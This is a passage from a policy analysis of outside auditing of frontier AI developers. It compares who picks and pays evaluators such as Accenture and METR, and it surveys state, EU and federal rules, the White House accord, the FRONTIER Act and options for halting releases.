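The same day, Anthropic announced that Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies had run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture therefore appears to fail the condition on other business. Anthropic also pays for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Accenture may still do the job well, since it has to protect its reputation with many other clients. But a harsh finding could damage two sources of its income, much as it could have at Arthur Andersen.

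David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That answers the suspicion that Anthropic is buying favourable reviews, but not concerns about personal ties or money from investors in AI companies.

METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public, which is some evidence in its favour. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Sacks has called outside assessments in general "pseudoscience", so he is not neutral either. METR could answer the rest of the criticism by publishing its staff's financial interests in, and close relationships at, the companies it reviews, and by keeping people with such ties off the relevant reviews.

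The three conditions in the researchers' letter are a sensible minimum, but they would not have fixed the problem in Gujarat. An auditor there could have met them by charging a flat fee and doing no other work for the factory, and would still have wanted the factory's business the following year. METR takes no fee, but much of its work depends on access that developers grant. A stricter test would also cover who selects the reviewer and who decides whether the reviewer comes back.

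### Who could pay instead?

Anthropic says that, in the long term, the money for outside review should come from "pooled or government sources". Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

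| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory |
| Gujarat's new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR, from its own funds |
| Koivula and Tlaie's proposal | The common fund | AI companies and donors, through the fund |

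The proposal is close to what worked in Gujarat but leaves out the repeat checks on the assessors' work. It may also be too small. Anthropic's pledge to the Accenture programme averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution Koivula and Tlaie expected from any single company. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can stop paying, though it would have to leave the whole fund publicly instead of quietly replacing one evaluator.

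Government funding would remove that threat but add political pressure. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials distrusted some of the groups best suited to reviewing models because of their perceived ideology. An evaluator that relied on annual grants might worry about pleasing the officials who award them. A compulsory levy on developers, paid to a body whose members serve fixed terms, would protect evaluators from both threats.

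The prospect of a job can influence a reviewer as much as a fee. Early drafts of a California bill, AB 1405, would have barred auditors from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The version that became law in September 2026 bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. It also has a general rule against conflicts of interest, but an auditor could still write a generous report and start negotiating for a job within days of finishing the audit.

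### What the law requires

Independence is of little use if a company can refuse to have a reviewer. The table lists the main rules and proposals as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Outside review it requires | If a company refuses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent assessment in some cases | It can decline to sign, but must show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act | In operation |
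| California's SB 53 | None | No penalty for going without a reviewer | In force |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | None, but they set standards for auditors | No penalty for going without an auditor | Signed in September 2026; main rules due by 2028 and 2029 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | No penalty for going without a reviewer | Enacted; amended in 2026 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits of compliance | It breaks state law | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
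| White House accord | An external auditor | No penalty | Signed in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Annual audits, and continuing assessment of the largest developers | Fines, if the bill passes | Not law; under revision |

The European Union's Code of Practice goes furthest among the rules already in operation. MINT Research notes that companies that sign it must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. But the AI Act also applies to companies that do not sign, and it allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. Those companies can still argue that they have met their legal duties without an outside evaluator.

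In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed the next year, instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they are not required to use any.

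SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, tells a state agency to set rules by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the company under review can pay the assessor at market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result, and no developer has to hire one. An earlier draft would have set up a state commission and minimum standards, but legislators removed both in August, according to BSA, a software industry group that had opposed them. The law still gives developers a small incentive to hire an assessor, because a court can take an audit into account if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, though the audit does not decide the case. AB 1405 adds a public register of auditors, which anyone selling an audit covered by the law will have to join by 2029.

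New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. A developer that fails to publish the required documents risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Another bill before the New York State Senate would add outside verifiers. Illinois has gone further than both states. From 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries.

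Fines of this size are unlikely to deter the largest companies by themselves. In September, the headline of NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and the largest European fine would be about $2.1 billion. Even a small fine has some effect, because a state's lawsuit can also alarm customers and investors, but the fine gives a company little financial reason to delay a valuable release.

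A further weakness is that Illinois' audits begin more than a year from now, by which time developers will have released several new generations of models. The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws seem to recognise this. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on developers to agree immediately on a way to pace their work that third parties could verify. It said that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

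### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. Companies that train frontier models should establish four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
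3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, NDTV Profit reports. Unless the companies add their own rules, each can choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

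The board committee would be weakest at Meta and SpaceX, where Mark Zuckerberg and Musk could replace any member who insisted on changes.

The accord still has some value because six companies have publicly accepted that an outsider should check their controls, and a company that now refuses will have to explain why. According to the text, it may also "make sense to codify" the steps into law.

### The FRONTIER Act

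Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a federal bill in July 2026 that would do much of this. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill treats developers differently depending on their size over the previous three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
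| Outside review | Annual audit of whether it follows its safety framework | Also continuing assessment of whether its safeguards are good enough |

Only government-licensed organisations could carry out the continuing assessments, and they would see unredacted documents. The bill allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Anthropic instead wants penalties tied to global revenue, which would affect the largest companies more.

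Each very large developer would hire its own assessor. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this model, expects competition to improve the assessors' methods and the government to revoke the licences of those who do poor work. Gujarat's auditors also faced competition and could lose their certificates, but they competed largely by charging less and demanding less. The threat of losing a licence works only if someone discovers the bad audits, so the government would need staff to repeat a random sample of the assessors' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

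The bill is far from certain to pass. In September it was waiting for a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and an OpenAI executive had endorsed its plan for outside reviews. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which may help her.

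The federal package's effect on state law matters as much as its own requirements. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the original package would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build models, and that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Illinois' audits might then never begin. Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law.

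### Who could order a stop?

None of these laws and proposals lets an outside reviewer halt a training run or a release. There are several ways to give someone that power, or at least to make it harder for a company to ignore a warning.

The quickest way to make outside review binding is a contract like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, which lets an outside supervisor halt certain actions. The contract could specify what evidence would justify a halt, much as stock exchanges suspend trading when prices reach a preset level, so that nobody has to design the rule in a crisis. The main drawback is that a developer that signs alone may have to stop while its rivals continue. The developer might also break the contract, and if the supervisor had to sue, a judgment would probably come long after the training run had finished. In a stronger version, suggested by OpenAI's agreements with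 California and Delaware, a state official can enforce the company's promises.

A developer could change who controls its safety staff without bringing in an outsider. Caputo proposes that the board approve appointments to the safety team, that managers not be free to remove its members, and that the team have a dedicated budget that does not depend on the company's growth. He takes the idea from independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and are hard to dismiss.

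The main drawback is slower decisions, since staff whom managers cannot dismiss can obstruct good projects as well as bad ones. The design also depends on the board, so it would offer little protection where a founder can replace the directors.

A less expensive option is to name a decision-maker who must answer every warning in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a supervisor read the full record of each decision and the public read a summary. Only the supervisor would see the names of the people who had objected, so that junior staff could speak up safely. If something went wrong, reviewers would consider whether the decision had been reasonable at the time, not just whether it had turned out badly.

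This gives nobody new power to stop anything, and an executive with secure control might write a poor answer and carry on. Its main drawback is that it can make people defensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. An executive might similarly avoid a useful but risky safety experiment, or put more effort into protecting themselves in writing than into understanding the warning. Even so, a developer could start next week without giving competitors any technical information.

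Only a public regulator could stop every developer in its territory, regardless of who controls each company's votes. The European Commission can already ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine a developer that refuses. Anthropic wants the US government to have the power to block deployments, but that power would not cover training or internal use. Fathom wants the FRONTIER Act to let the government step in earlier and require companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

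The main drawback is that a regulator can do damage if it is slow, poorly informed or politically biased. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a central agency could adapt quickly enough. He proposes that developers choose among competing private certifiers authorised by the government. Developers that joined would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This might encourage developers to accept review sooner, but one that refused would lose only the legal protection, and nobody could halt its work. Developers might also look for the most lenient certifier, a risk that Ball tries to limit through government oversight.

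A regulator could reduce the risk of error by issuing short emergency orders that expire unless a court or an independent panel renews them. To know when to issue one, it would need its own technical staff and permanent access to the companies' records. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and only later became law. Developers could also begin with contracts, but unlike a statute, a contract would stop binding the company if a founder with a majority of the votes refused to renew it.
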